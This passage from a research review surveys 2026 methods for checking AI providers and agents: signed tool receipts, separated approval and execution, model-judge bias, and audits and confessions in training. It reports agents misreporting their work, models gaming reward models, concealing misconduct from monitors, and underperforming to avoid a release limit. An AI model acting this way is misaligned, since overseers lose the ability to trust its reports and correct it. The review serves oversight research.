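The evidence is weakest on billing. The experiments covered substitute models and coarse rounding, but not inflated token counts. *IMMACULATE* argues mathematically that inventing tokens is equivalent to running a different model with dummy steps added, which the proof should expose. The argument is reasonable because the proof covers the token count, but no measured detection rate supports it. The method also fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's questions. As evidence that customers have reason to worry, the paper cites forum posts complaining that models had become worse under the same name. These anecdotes about quality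 are not evidence that anyone has billed for tokens that did not exist.

### Evidence from outside the provider, and its price

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider can defeat audits that rely on evidence the provider supplies. The paper names three ways to get evidence the provider does not control: trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs of the computation, and a rerun of the computation by a third party.

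Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can sign a statement of which program it ran and what the program produced, and the owner cannot change that statement. According to *IMMACULATE*, sealing the computation reduces performance by about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 processor. Only certain NVIDIA chips offer the feature, and providers that use Google's or Amazon's processors would have to redesign much of their equipment. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *IMMACULATE* partly depends on the same trust, since its prototype produced the proofs in a sealed area of an ordinary processor.

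Purely cryptographic proofs don't require trusting the manufacturer and can keep the model secret, but they are slow. Existing systems handle only whole-number arithmetic, which modern graphics processors do inefficiently, and *IMMACULATE* calls them impractical for commercial services.

The simplest check is for a third party to run the computation again, which works well for open models. The third party can avoid repeating everything by checking a finished text in one pass, which is faster than generating it token by token, or by verifying a random sample of the model's internal steps. If the model is secret, the provider would have to give the model and its hidden reasoning to someone it trusts, and customers would have to let an outsider read their questions.

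Nobody knows how much overbilling there is, and whether these controls are worth paying for depends on that. If trusted hardware added 20% to every bill, an honest $100 bill would become $120, and the customer would gain only if the provider would otherwise have padded its bills by more than 20%. Rerunning a random 1% of answers would add about $1. It would recover little money directly, so it would be useful mainly as a deterrent.

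Even if it counts every token accurately, a provider can let its model reason or explore for longer than a task requires and bill for the extra tokens. Bai and colleagues found that when an agent attempted the same problem several times, its most expensive runs were no more likely to succeed than those of moderate cost, and involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Expense claims can be wasteful in the same way, as when an employee submits a genuine receipt for a better hotel than the trip required.

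## Receipts and separate checkers tested on AI agents

A customer who keeps an execution log still has to compare it with the agent's report, which is slow when the log is long. In 2026 several researchers built software that does the comparison automatically, using a signed receipt for each tool call. Others divided an agent's work between separate programs, as an employer splits the handling of an expense payment between an approver and an accountant. Most of these researchers tested their own systems on cases they had written themselves.

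### A signed receipt for every tool call

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a runtime called NabaOS that issues the receipts. After each tool call, the runtime writes a receipt containing:

- an identification number, the time and the length of the call
- the name of the tool
- a hash of the request and a hash of the output (a hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data)
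- the number of results
- selected facts from the output, such as prices or senders' names
- a signature

The runtime calculates the signature from the receipt's contents and a secret key. Nobody can calculate a valid signature without the key, and altering a signed field invalidates the existing signature. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number but never the key, so any receipt it makes up will fail the signature check.

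Suppose a user asks for emails from Alice. The runtime searches the mailbox, finds three and writes a receipt with a result count of 3. The model then reports five emails and cites that receipt. The checking software looks up the receipt, recalculates the signature to confirm that nobody has changed it, and compares its count with the model's. The counts differ, so the software flags the claim before the user relies on it. If the model had never searched the mailbox, the receipt number it cited would not exist.

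NabaOS also asks the model to label each claim as a tool result, an inference or a statement from an outside source, and to cite a receipt where there is one. Models complied 85% to 92% of the time. The software treats an unlabelled report as unsupported. The labels matter most for inferences such as "Alice is worried about the deadline", which may be a fair reading of her emails but was not returned by any tool.

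Basu tested the system on 1,200 reports that contained a false claim and 600 that did not:

| False claim | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a price or a name | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

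The software wrongly flagged 4% of the clean reports and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences found only 45% of the false claims. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because Basu gives an overall rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average about 87%.

The main limit is that Basu inserted the false claims into correct reports, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Agents' own false claims may be vaguer, such as "I went through Alice's messages", which contains no number to compare with a receipt. The false alarms could also be a problem where false claims are rare. If 1% of reports contained a false claim and the software caught 91% of those, fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

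The signature formula that Basu prints covers the hashes, the tool's name and the time, but it also leaves out the result count, which the text says is protected. Someone who could edit stored receipts might change the 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature. Recounting the results in the original output, which the signature does cover, would expose the change.

### What a receipt leaves unproved

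An agent's claim can match its receipt exactly even when the work is flawed. Like any execution log, a receipt for a passed test doesn't show whether the agent tested the wrong feature or wrote a test that always passes. A receipt for saving a file shows that the file exists, but its contents could be worthless, like the medical records that some agents invented when they could not download the real ones.

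The receipt also records whatever the tool returned, including any errors. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the responses rated "fully verified" were correct, and most of the incorrect ones resulted from bad data returned by the tool.

A receipt can be genuine and cover only part of the work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of the 82 readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A hash of such a reading is valid but does not cover the rest of the page. The agent that opened 11 of 80 files could similarly have produced 11 valid receipts. Somebody would find the shortfall only by comparing the number of receipts with the 80 files in the request.

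### Receipts signed by the service that was called

Basu's receipts protect against a model that makes false claims, but not against the company that operates the runtime, which holds the key and could sign anything. Giving the customer a copy of the key would not settle a dispute, because the same key both checks and creates signatures, so each side could accuse the other of forgery.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign the receipt instead. This resembles an airline emailing its receipts directly to the employer. The proposed system, called Sello, works as follows:

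1. The agent presents a signed authorisation that contains its owner's public encryption key. Replacing that key with another would invalidate the authorisation.
2. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log whose design exposes any later change or deletion.
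4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the authorisation, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its operator has the services' signing keys, so neither can forge a receipt, even with full control of the runtime. The method uses a different kind of signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the service can create. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log. Figuera measured these times but did not test how many false reports the system would catch.

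An agent that contacts no outside service leaves no receipts. A coding agent that works on a single machine could therefore report a test it never ran, and the lack of a receipt would not expose the false claim, because a real test would leave none either. The method is better suited to work that involves other companies, such as booking travel or sending payments. Even then, a service could collude with the operator, or the log might return ten receipts when it holds twenty. The owner could verify all ten without learning that the others exist. At the time of the paper, no service had adopted Sello, and Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to.

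### Tying each claim to its evidence

A genuine receipt can also support the wrong claim, as when an employee resubmits a copied airline ticket the following month. Similarly, an agent's report could contain a real quotation but come with a real execution log from a different job. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that joins the exact words of a claim, the passage cited for it, the version of the source, and the steps the agent took. A single hash covers all four, so it no longer matches if any of them is replaced.

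The researchers swapped parts between records 1,280 times, and the software detected 1,275 of the swaps. When they moved claims from one record to another, the joint record caught 99% of them. Keeping a citation and a log side by side caught only 18%, or 23% when the two carried the same job number.

This shows that the record is intact, but a person or another program still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. For example, an intact record could pair the claim "sales rose 40%" with the passage "sales rose 4%". In a separate test, Hu and colleagues compared ways of making this decision on 384 pairs of claims and passages. A simple rule that counted shared words accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims. A stricter rule, which also looked for conflicts such as different numbers or names, accepted 7.3%. On kinds of error that the researchers had not used when adjusting the rules,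 the stricter rule accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims and a language model acting as judge accepted 12.5%.

The design assumes that the runtime records events accurately, because the hash protects whatever the runtime records, including events that never happened.

### Separating the agent from the power to act

Receipts help people check an agent's work afterwards, while segregation of duties can stop an action before it happens. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) divided an agent's work into four roles. A planner proposes an action, a gate applies fixed rules to it, an executor performs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval works once and applies to one exact file, which prevents the equivalent of altering an expense form after the manager has signed it.

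The main test used 117 disguised attempts at prohibited actions and 54 legitimate tasks:

| Arrangement | Prohibited actions carried out | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple rule check comes first | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full separation plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox limits which files a program can change, and these limits are enforced outside the agent. The sandbox accounts for the whole fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, so segregation of duties does not explain the full improvement. The sandbox works even when the gate approves something it should have refused.

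The sandbox also caused all the refusals of legitimate tasks. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox blocked, so giving both the same boundaries might prevent some of these refusals. The 7.7% figure relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attempts against the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, although individual attempts often had different results in the simulation.

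Jing also tried simply telling models to get approval before any dangerous action. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5 let through 90% of the disguised attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. However, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. A person might have refused many of those requests. The result is a good argument against letting agents approve their own requests, but weaker evidence about how well the instruction would work in a company where somebody reads them.

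Jing found that the audit log was complete when one program wrote to it, but lost 31% of its entries when eight programs wrote at once. An auditor using the incomplete log could have accused an agent of inventing a test that it had run. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write.

Jing's tests concern forbidden actions, so they don't measure whether separated duties reduce overstated completion. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. In its payment system, an agent can propose a payment, but separate software must authorise it and marks the transaction complete only after the supplier has delivered. The software rejected all 36 improper requests, accepted all eight proper ones, and withheld completion in all four cases of non-delivery. When the checks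 were built into the same software that ran the agent, 20 of the 36 improper requests went through.

The researchers prepared every request themselves and used no live model, so the perfect scores show only that the rules worked as written. The delivery rule is still a useful design because it makes completion depend on an event outside the agent's report. The rule needs a reliable record of that event, and Gong and colleagues point out that a payment record cannot serve as one.

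### Grading an auditor's independence

Companies now also use AI agents as auditors, which makes it harder to say whether an audit is independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it from 0 to 3 on three questions:

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent under audit or its operators | An outside party that appoints and pays the auditor, with a right of access |
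| What technology does the auditor share with the agent? | The same model family, tools and hosting | No AI component in common |
| Who could have altered the evidence? | The agent, because the evidence is its own account | Not even the provider, because sealed hardware produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that someone who wants a false claim to pass needs only one weakness.

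The paper's example is an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts. Under this standard control, a company pays a supplier's invoice only if it agrees with the order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Suppose the internal audit team checks this agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's ordinary logs. The audit scores 1 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. A duplicate invoice with a changed payee might fool both agents for the same reason, and an operator could rewrite the log afterwards without leaving a trace.

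In a stronger audit, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, an ordinary program to match the documents, and records that reveal tampering. The program compares the fields exactly, so it would always catch the duplicate invoice. This audit scores 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2.

Ghanem and Al-Bander make an analytical case, without running any agents or processing any invoices. They calculate that the internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the kinds of fault that leave a trace in ordinary logs. They assume that 90% of one agent's misses have a cause that affects both agents, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assume that the audit team reports 60% of those findings, which gives the 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%. None of these figures includes faults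 that the human auditors find themselves.

The overall grade can also rank two audits in the wrong order. In the same calculations, an internal team with a different model and secure records finds at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, but gets a grade of 1 because it is internal. An audit that scores 2 on every question finds as little as 45.8%. An organisation choosing between auditors would do better to look at all three grades.

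### Do different models make different mistakes?

Researchers have measured how often models share errors on several kinds of task. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

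Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing both the agent and its checker with better models could therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share that both models make. Shared errors also make a checker lenient, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

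Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the two checkers in the earlier example, which each miss 20% of false claims, had errors this correlated, about 10% of false claims would get past both, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

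Kohli converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. With n judges and an average correlation of c, that number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

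Choosing models from different developers helped only a little. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between those from different ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, found a wider gap, with 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different instructions, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. As a group, they still outperformed every individual judge, unlike Kohli's panel, so a panel can be useful even if its judges are much less independent than their number suggests.

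Kohli estimates that people's errors are much less correlated, and that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The calculation treats people as interchangeable, though, and people also disagreed about many of the sentences. Exam questions, sentences and product labels also differ from agents' reports. Two models may find it easier to agree correctly that a file is missing than to agree correctly on what an ambiguous sentence means, or both may accept the same plausible excuse for the missing file.

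### Judges that favour their own family

Models can also be biased towards work from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families choose the better of two answers. They compared how the same answers fared with different judges, because a strong family's answers should win often with any judge. Gemma's answers received 54% support from the Gemma judge and 46% from the other three. All four families showed such a gap, of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

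The judges may partly be responding to familiarity, because models can more easily predict text from their own family. A statistical adjustment for this reduced the effect by 61%. The judges also changed their choice in 55% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. All the models in the study are several generations old, so current judges may be more consistent.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models acting as judges favor their own work even when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass a failed requirement if the work was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures might wrongly pass over 15% of its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but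 did not eliminate it.

The bias varies between models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own work higher scores than its quality justified, but two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. An organisation that relies on one model to check another could test that pair on work whose quality it already knows.

### Fixed checks, better evidence and human samples

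A reviewer from another model family is the easiest remedy to try, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best such reviewer scored 32.3% on a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its flags are correct. A review without a second model scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another second-model reviewer scored only 24.0%. Which model reviews the work may therefore matter more than whether it differs from the agent, though the study had too little data to be sure.

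Ordinary software is often a better checker than a language model if it can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checkers with human verdicts on 120 completed computer tasks. A program written to inspect the state of each application agreed with people on 113 tasks, and a language model acting as judge agreed on 95. The program could read the contents of a file, while the model had to work from partial views of the screen, where a nearly correct result can look finished.

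Such a program is not biased toward any model family, but somebody has to write one for each kind of task, and it checks only what that person thought of. It can confirm that a report has ten sections and still fail to detect that they are nonsense.

Model judges also improve when they get better evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges take an agent's confident closing statement as a sign that it finished the job. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a judge that receives specific success criteria for each task, the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, and the full record of actions. This judge wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed tasks, compared with more than 30% for earlier judges. Much of the weakness of model judges may therefore come from the evidence they receive, and giving them more costs less than hiring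 another reviewer.

People can judge cases that no fixed check was written to cover, but this takes a lot of work. *AgentHorizon* (2026) notes that checking one long job may mean looking through hundreds of screenshots and log entries. Reviewers also disagree with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two of the reviewers chose the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs of answers, although deciding which answer is better is more subjective than deciding whether an agent sent an email.

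Human review of a random sample takes less work than reviewing every run, and it can measure how often the automatic checks are wrong. For *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed ten random runs for each type of application and compared their verdicts with an automatic checker's. Ten runs are enough to expose a very poor checker but not a moderately poor one. If the checker were wrong on 5% of runs, there would be about a 60% chance that the experts would find no errors in a sample of ten.

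The sample should include reports that every automatic checker has passed, because nobody would otherwise read them again. If 9.1% of these reports were wrong, the same share as among Kohli's unanimous verdicts, a reviewer who recognised every error would need to check 32 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

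## Random audits as a deterrent in AI training

Reviewing a random sample of reports can show how often an agent misreports its work, but it does not by itself give the agent a reason to stop. Employees who hear that an audit has caught a colleague may become more careful, but the effect of an audit on a model depends on whether anyone uses the result in training.

### What a fine means for a model

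A model's behaviour depends on its weights and the text it receives, and the weights normally stay fixed while customers use it. If an audit exposes a false report, the customer can correct it or refuse to pay, but the model loses nothing and is just as likely to write a similar report the next day.

A warning can still influence a deployed model, because it becomes part of the model's input. The effect is hard to predict, since Kouremetis's warning reduced cheating overall but increased it in four models. Such a warning can work even if nobody carries out the threat, because a model with fixed weights cannot learn that the threat is empty unless its input includes records of earlier jobs. The callers at the fundraising company, by contrast, could notice when the deductions stopped.

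An audit during training can change a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An audit that lowers the reward for a false report should make similar reports rarer. When Agarwal and colleagues describe a model as "incentivized" to do something, they mean only that the training signal makes the behaviour more probable. This can happen without the model reasoning about rewards or having any information about audits.

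Even when the deterrence condition holds and honesty is the better strategy, audits may not deter a model in training. A person who realises that honesty is in their interest can become honest at once, but training changes a model in small steps and may never reach the better behaviour. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies a team of agents that shares a reward for every completed task, including unsafe ones. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then loses the reward. Random audits penalise agents that stay silent.

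Suppose that every task has k witnesses and that each agent independently stays silent with probability p. If the unsafe tasks are worth B in total, and silence by every agent costs the team D in expected fines and other costs, the team's average reward is:

Bp^k − Dp

With four witnesses per task, B = 1 and D = 1.5, a team that always stays silent earns −0.5 and a team that always reports earns 0. But if a silent team starts reporting 10% of the time, its reward drops to −0.69. All four witnesses stay silent on only 66% of tasks, so the team loses about a third of its task rewards but still incurs 90% of the penalties for silence. Training then pushes the agents back towards silence. It favours reporting only if each witness already stays silent less than about 72% of the time. Any D above 1 makes always reporting better than always staying silent, but D would have to exceed 4 for training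 to move a fully silent team towards reporting.

Casheekar and Tangirala also trained small neural networks on 24 arrangements of tasks and witnesses. When all the agents shared one network and acted independently, none of the 48 runs ended with the agents stopping nearly all the unsafe tasks and completing at least 90% of the legitimate ones. With the same audit budget, all 48 runs succeeded when a single random draw decided every agent's action. These networks were not language models, and each game lasted only one step. Even so, the calculation suggests that a much smaller audit budget could be enough if audits begin before a team has learned to stay silent.

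### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested audits during language model training. Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so the chat model can learn to write answers that score well without being good. The researchers trained chat models with 1 to 2 billion weights using reward models of similar size. For a better measure of quality, they averaged the scores of two larger reward models.

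Without audits, 41% to 66% of the increase in reward had no matching improvement in the better measure. The researchers call this excess "rent", the economists' word for income obtained without producing anything of equal value. The models learned to fake different things depending on the reward model. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

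For the audit experiment, the researchers used one chat model and one reward model, both from the Qwen family. An answer that escaped the audit kept its ordinary score, P. An audited answer received:

G − F × max(0, P − G − t)

Here G is the better score, F is the size of the fine and t is a tolerance for small overstatements. The researchers set t so that only 10% of answers exceeded it before this stage of training. If t is 1, an answer with an ordinary score of 3 and a better score of 1 is overstated by 2, which is 1 more than the tolerance. An audit then reduces its reward from 3 to −4 if F is 5, or to −49 if F is 50. Tax authorities do much the same when they correct a return and add a penalty.

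The experiment paired audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% with fines of 50, 20 and 5, so the audit rate multiplied by the fine was always 1. Two models from another family, Gemma, then compared each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with those it gave before this training. The Gemma models served as judges because the audits had already used the better measure in training, so that measure was no longer neutral.

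| Audit rate | Fine | How often judges preferred the trained model | Share of the reward increase without matching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% | 37% |
| 100% | None | 75.7% | None |

Becker's model predicts that the three audit rates with fines will deter equally. Instead, the judges' win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Rare, severe audits did only slightly better than no audits. Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%, and raising it from 5% to 20% added only half a point.

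The rare audits look better in the last column. They halved the unearned part of the reward, a reduction similar to that from the 5% audits, even though the answers hardly improved. A developer who mainly wants to stop inflated claims might care more about this column than about the win rate. However, the column relies on the same measure as the audits, so training may have improved it directly.

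### Why a rare fine teaches badly

An employee can take a large fine into account without ever paying it, but a fine affects a model's training only through the answers that incur it. Each training step in this experiment used 512 answers, eight for each of 64 prompts. A 2% audit rate covers about ten of them, and a 20% rate covers about 100.

The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and the difference determines how strongly the answer affects the weights. The most extreme negative difference was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −28.7 with 2% audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their result to a few heavily fined answers dominating each update, which leaves the other answers little influence. The disadvantage of rare fines might therefore be smaller with a training method that rescales rewards according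 to their spread, which this one did not do.

Frequent audits also apply the better measure to more answers, which could improve a model even without deterrence. To separate the two effects, the researchers audited 5% of answers and corrected the scores without imposing a fine. The win rate rose by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with a fine, so the fine accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement at that audit rate. They did not repeat this comparison at 20%, where four times as many answers received the better score.

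The experiment was small, with three training runs at each of the three audit rates, all using the same pair of models. The chat model had 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The experiment tested single answers to questions, not agents reporting on long jobs. The tests for invented facts covered only models trained without audits, so it is unclear whether audits would have reduced invention. The result is a reason to prefer regular mild audits during training, but it does not identify a rate that would suit a larger model.

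### Audits aimed at suspicious answers

Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits. They checked an answer whenever the main reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. They set the threshold to select 5% of answers at the start, but the two models' scores diverged as training went on, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

The judges preferred the model trained with targeted audits 73.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the model trained with 5% random audits, but the difference could be due to chance. Targeting also used more audits, which may account for much of the difference. Per thousand audits, the win rate improved by 0.28 percentage points with random selection and 0.26 with targeting. The cost of random audits is also predictable, because the rate stays where the developer sets it.

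Training with a fixed audit threshold can push a model's answers just below it, much as a receipt limit encourages employees to split their claims. With a fixed threshold, 3.7% more answers fell just below it than a smooth curve predicted. Under random audits, the excess was 0.1%. This can happen even if the model has no information about the rule, because answers just below the threshold keep their full reward and training makes them more common. The evidence of avoidance is still preliminary, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero.

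Two alternatives to audits did worse than doing nothing. Penalising long answers reduced the win rate to 60.4%. Using the lower of two reward models' scores for each answer, roughly like requiring a second signature on an expense claim, reduced it to 61.4%.

### When a report decides what gets checked

Auditors can also choose what to check based on what the model reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a question and then rate how much each part of it influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. In a question about two job candidates, for example, the parts might include their race, their experience and whether they arrived late. An auditor can test a rating by changing only that part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Each test takes several attempts, so the auditor can check only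 some of the ratings.

Concentrating audits on the parts that the model rates as important penalises disclosure. Suppose that changing one part alters the answer half the time, so the truthful rating is 0.5. An auditor who tests the part three times gets only a rough estimate, so a model that gives the truthful rating receives an average penalty of 0.083, the mean squared error between the rating and the estimate. If the model rates the part at 0, nobody checks it and the model receives no penalty.

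If the auditor checks 20% of ratings regardless of their value, a truthful rating leads to an average loss of 0.017 and a false zero to 0.067, so the model does better by rating truthfully. Zhang and colleagues found that a mixed rule can also work, where most of the audit budget is allocated according to the model's ratings and a small part is spread equally across all factors.

In a simulation, an agent always chose the most profitable ratings. When the ratings determined what was audited, the agent falsely set 36.9% of them to zero. When audits ignored the ratings, all the ratings were truthful. A mixed rule, which reserved 10% of the budget for audits that ignored the ratings, made about 98% of them truthful. A bonus for each checked factor that the agent had rated above zero backfired, because the agent began to exaggerate factors that did not matter. The proof for the mixed rule is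 narrower than the simulation, since it compares truthful reporting only with leaving everything out.

The tests on real models support the theory less strongly. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models chose from a list of possible reports. When the expected reward was printed beside each report, the models almost always chose omission under the first rule and truth under the second. But they had been instructed to choose the highest figure shown, so this mostly shows that they could follow an instruction. Given only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, omissions increased under the first rule, as predicted, but the researchers regard this as evidence only of the direction of the effect. All five models had fixed weights, so nobody yet knows whether training under these rules would produce the simulated behaviour.

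The same incentive could arise for an agent reporting on its work. If a developer investigates every report that mentions a problem and accepts the rest unchecked, training could reward agents for leaving problems out. The developer could avoid this by also checking a random share of reports that mention no problems.

### What happens if training ignores honesty

An audit that scores only whether a task succeeded does not reward honest reporting. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with exact answers. After the model had learned to admit its failures, they rewarded it only for correct answers.

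They repeated this training 20 times. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Some of this variation arose late in training. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten runs continued from the same halfway point with different random sampling and ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. A developer could therefore retrain a model, see the same accuracy as before and not notice that the model now admits far fewer of its failures.

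Admissions varied because the reward did not specify when the model should make them. Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied similarly, from 0% to 90% of answers, when no rule governed it. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of the 20 trained models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

This suggests rewarding honest admissions directly, but when Agarwal and colleagues gave a coding model a crude reward for declining problems, it learned to decline almost all of them. They had more success with the controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of their solver and auditor. The share of attempts in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed around 60% with fixed rewards. On a new set of problems, though, the solver abstained so often that it solved fewer than a model trained with a simple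 fixed reward. These results come from a single training run per method.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without rewarding failure. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated does not lose that reward by admitting it. A model that followed its instructions can also earn the honesty reward by accurately reporting that it did.

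OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge often accepted the labels. Yet by the end of training, the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

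Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly because an admission is easy to prove. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then brings more reward on average. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of tricking the judge, but in an honest one the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, which even a weak judge can verify. Confessing honestly is the better choice whenever it has more than a 50% chance of convincing the judge.

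Barak and colleagues compare the method to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to report itself. Most people who disclose their own misconduct have more to lose. An employee who admits to a false mileage claim normally has to repay the money and may lose the job. An employer could let staff keep the money and pay them extra for confessing, but they might then file more false claims. In confession training, the reward for cheating stays the same whether or not the model confesses, so confessing does not make cheating more or less rewarding. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. If a developer later used confessions to lower the reward for the original answers, confessing would penalise the model, as it does employees.

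A model cannot confess to violations it is unaware of. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an unnoticed mistake. An agent that misread a tool's output would probably repeat the error in its confession. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions honestly but leave out misconduct they don't cover.

In follow-up training, confessions improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on one where a score above 50% would prevent the model's release, which gave it a reason to underperform. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit.

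The judge can easily verify an admission, but a false claim that nothing went wrong may be as hard to check as the work itself. The tests also gave the model incentives to misbehave in its answers, not to lie in its confessions. Confessions are therefore a useful addition to random audits but do not replace them.

### Keeping some audits out of training

Penalising detected misconduct can also teach a model to conceal it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this risk as pressure on agents to adapt to monitoring. If training audits once found 10% of a model's reports to be false and now find 1%, the model may have become more honest or only better at hiding false reports.

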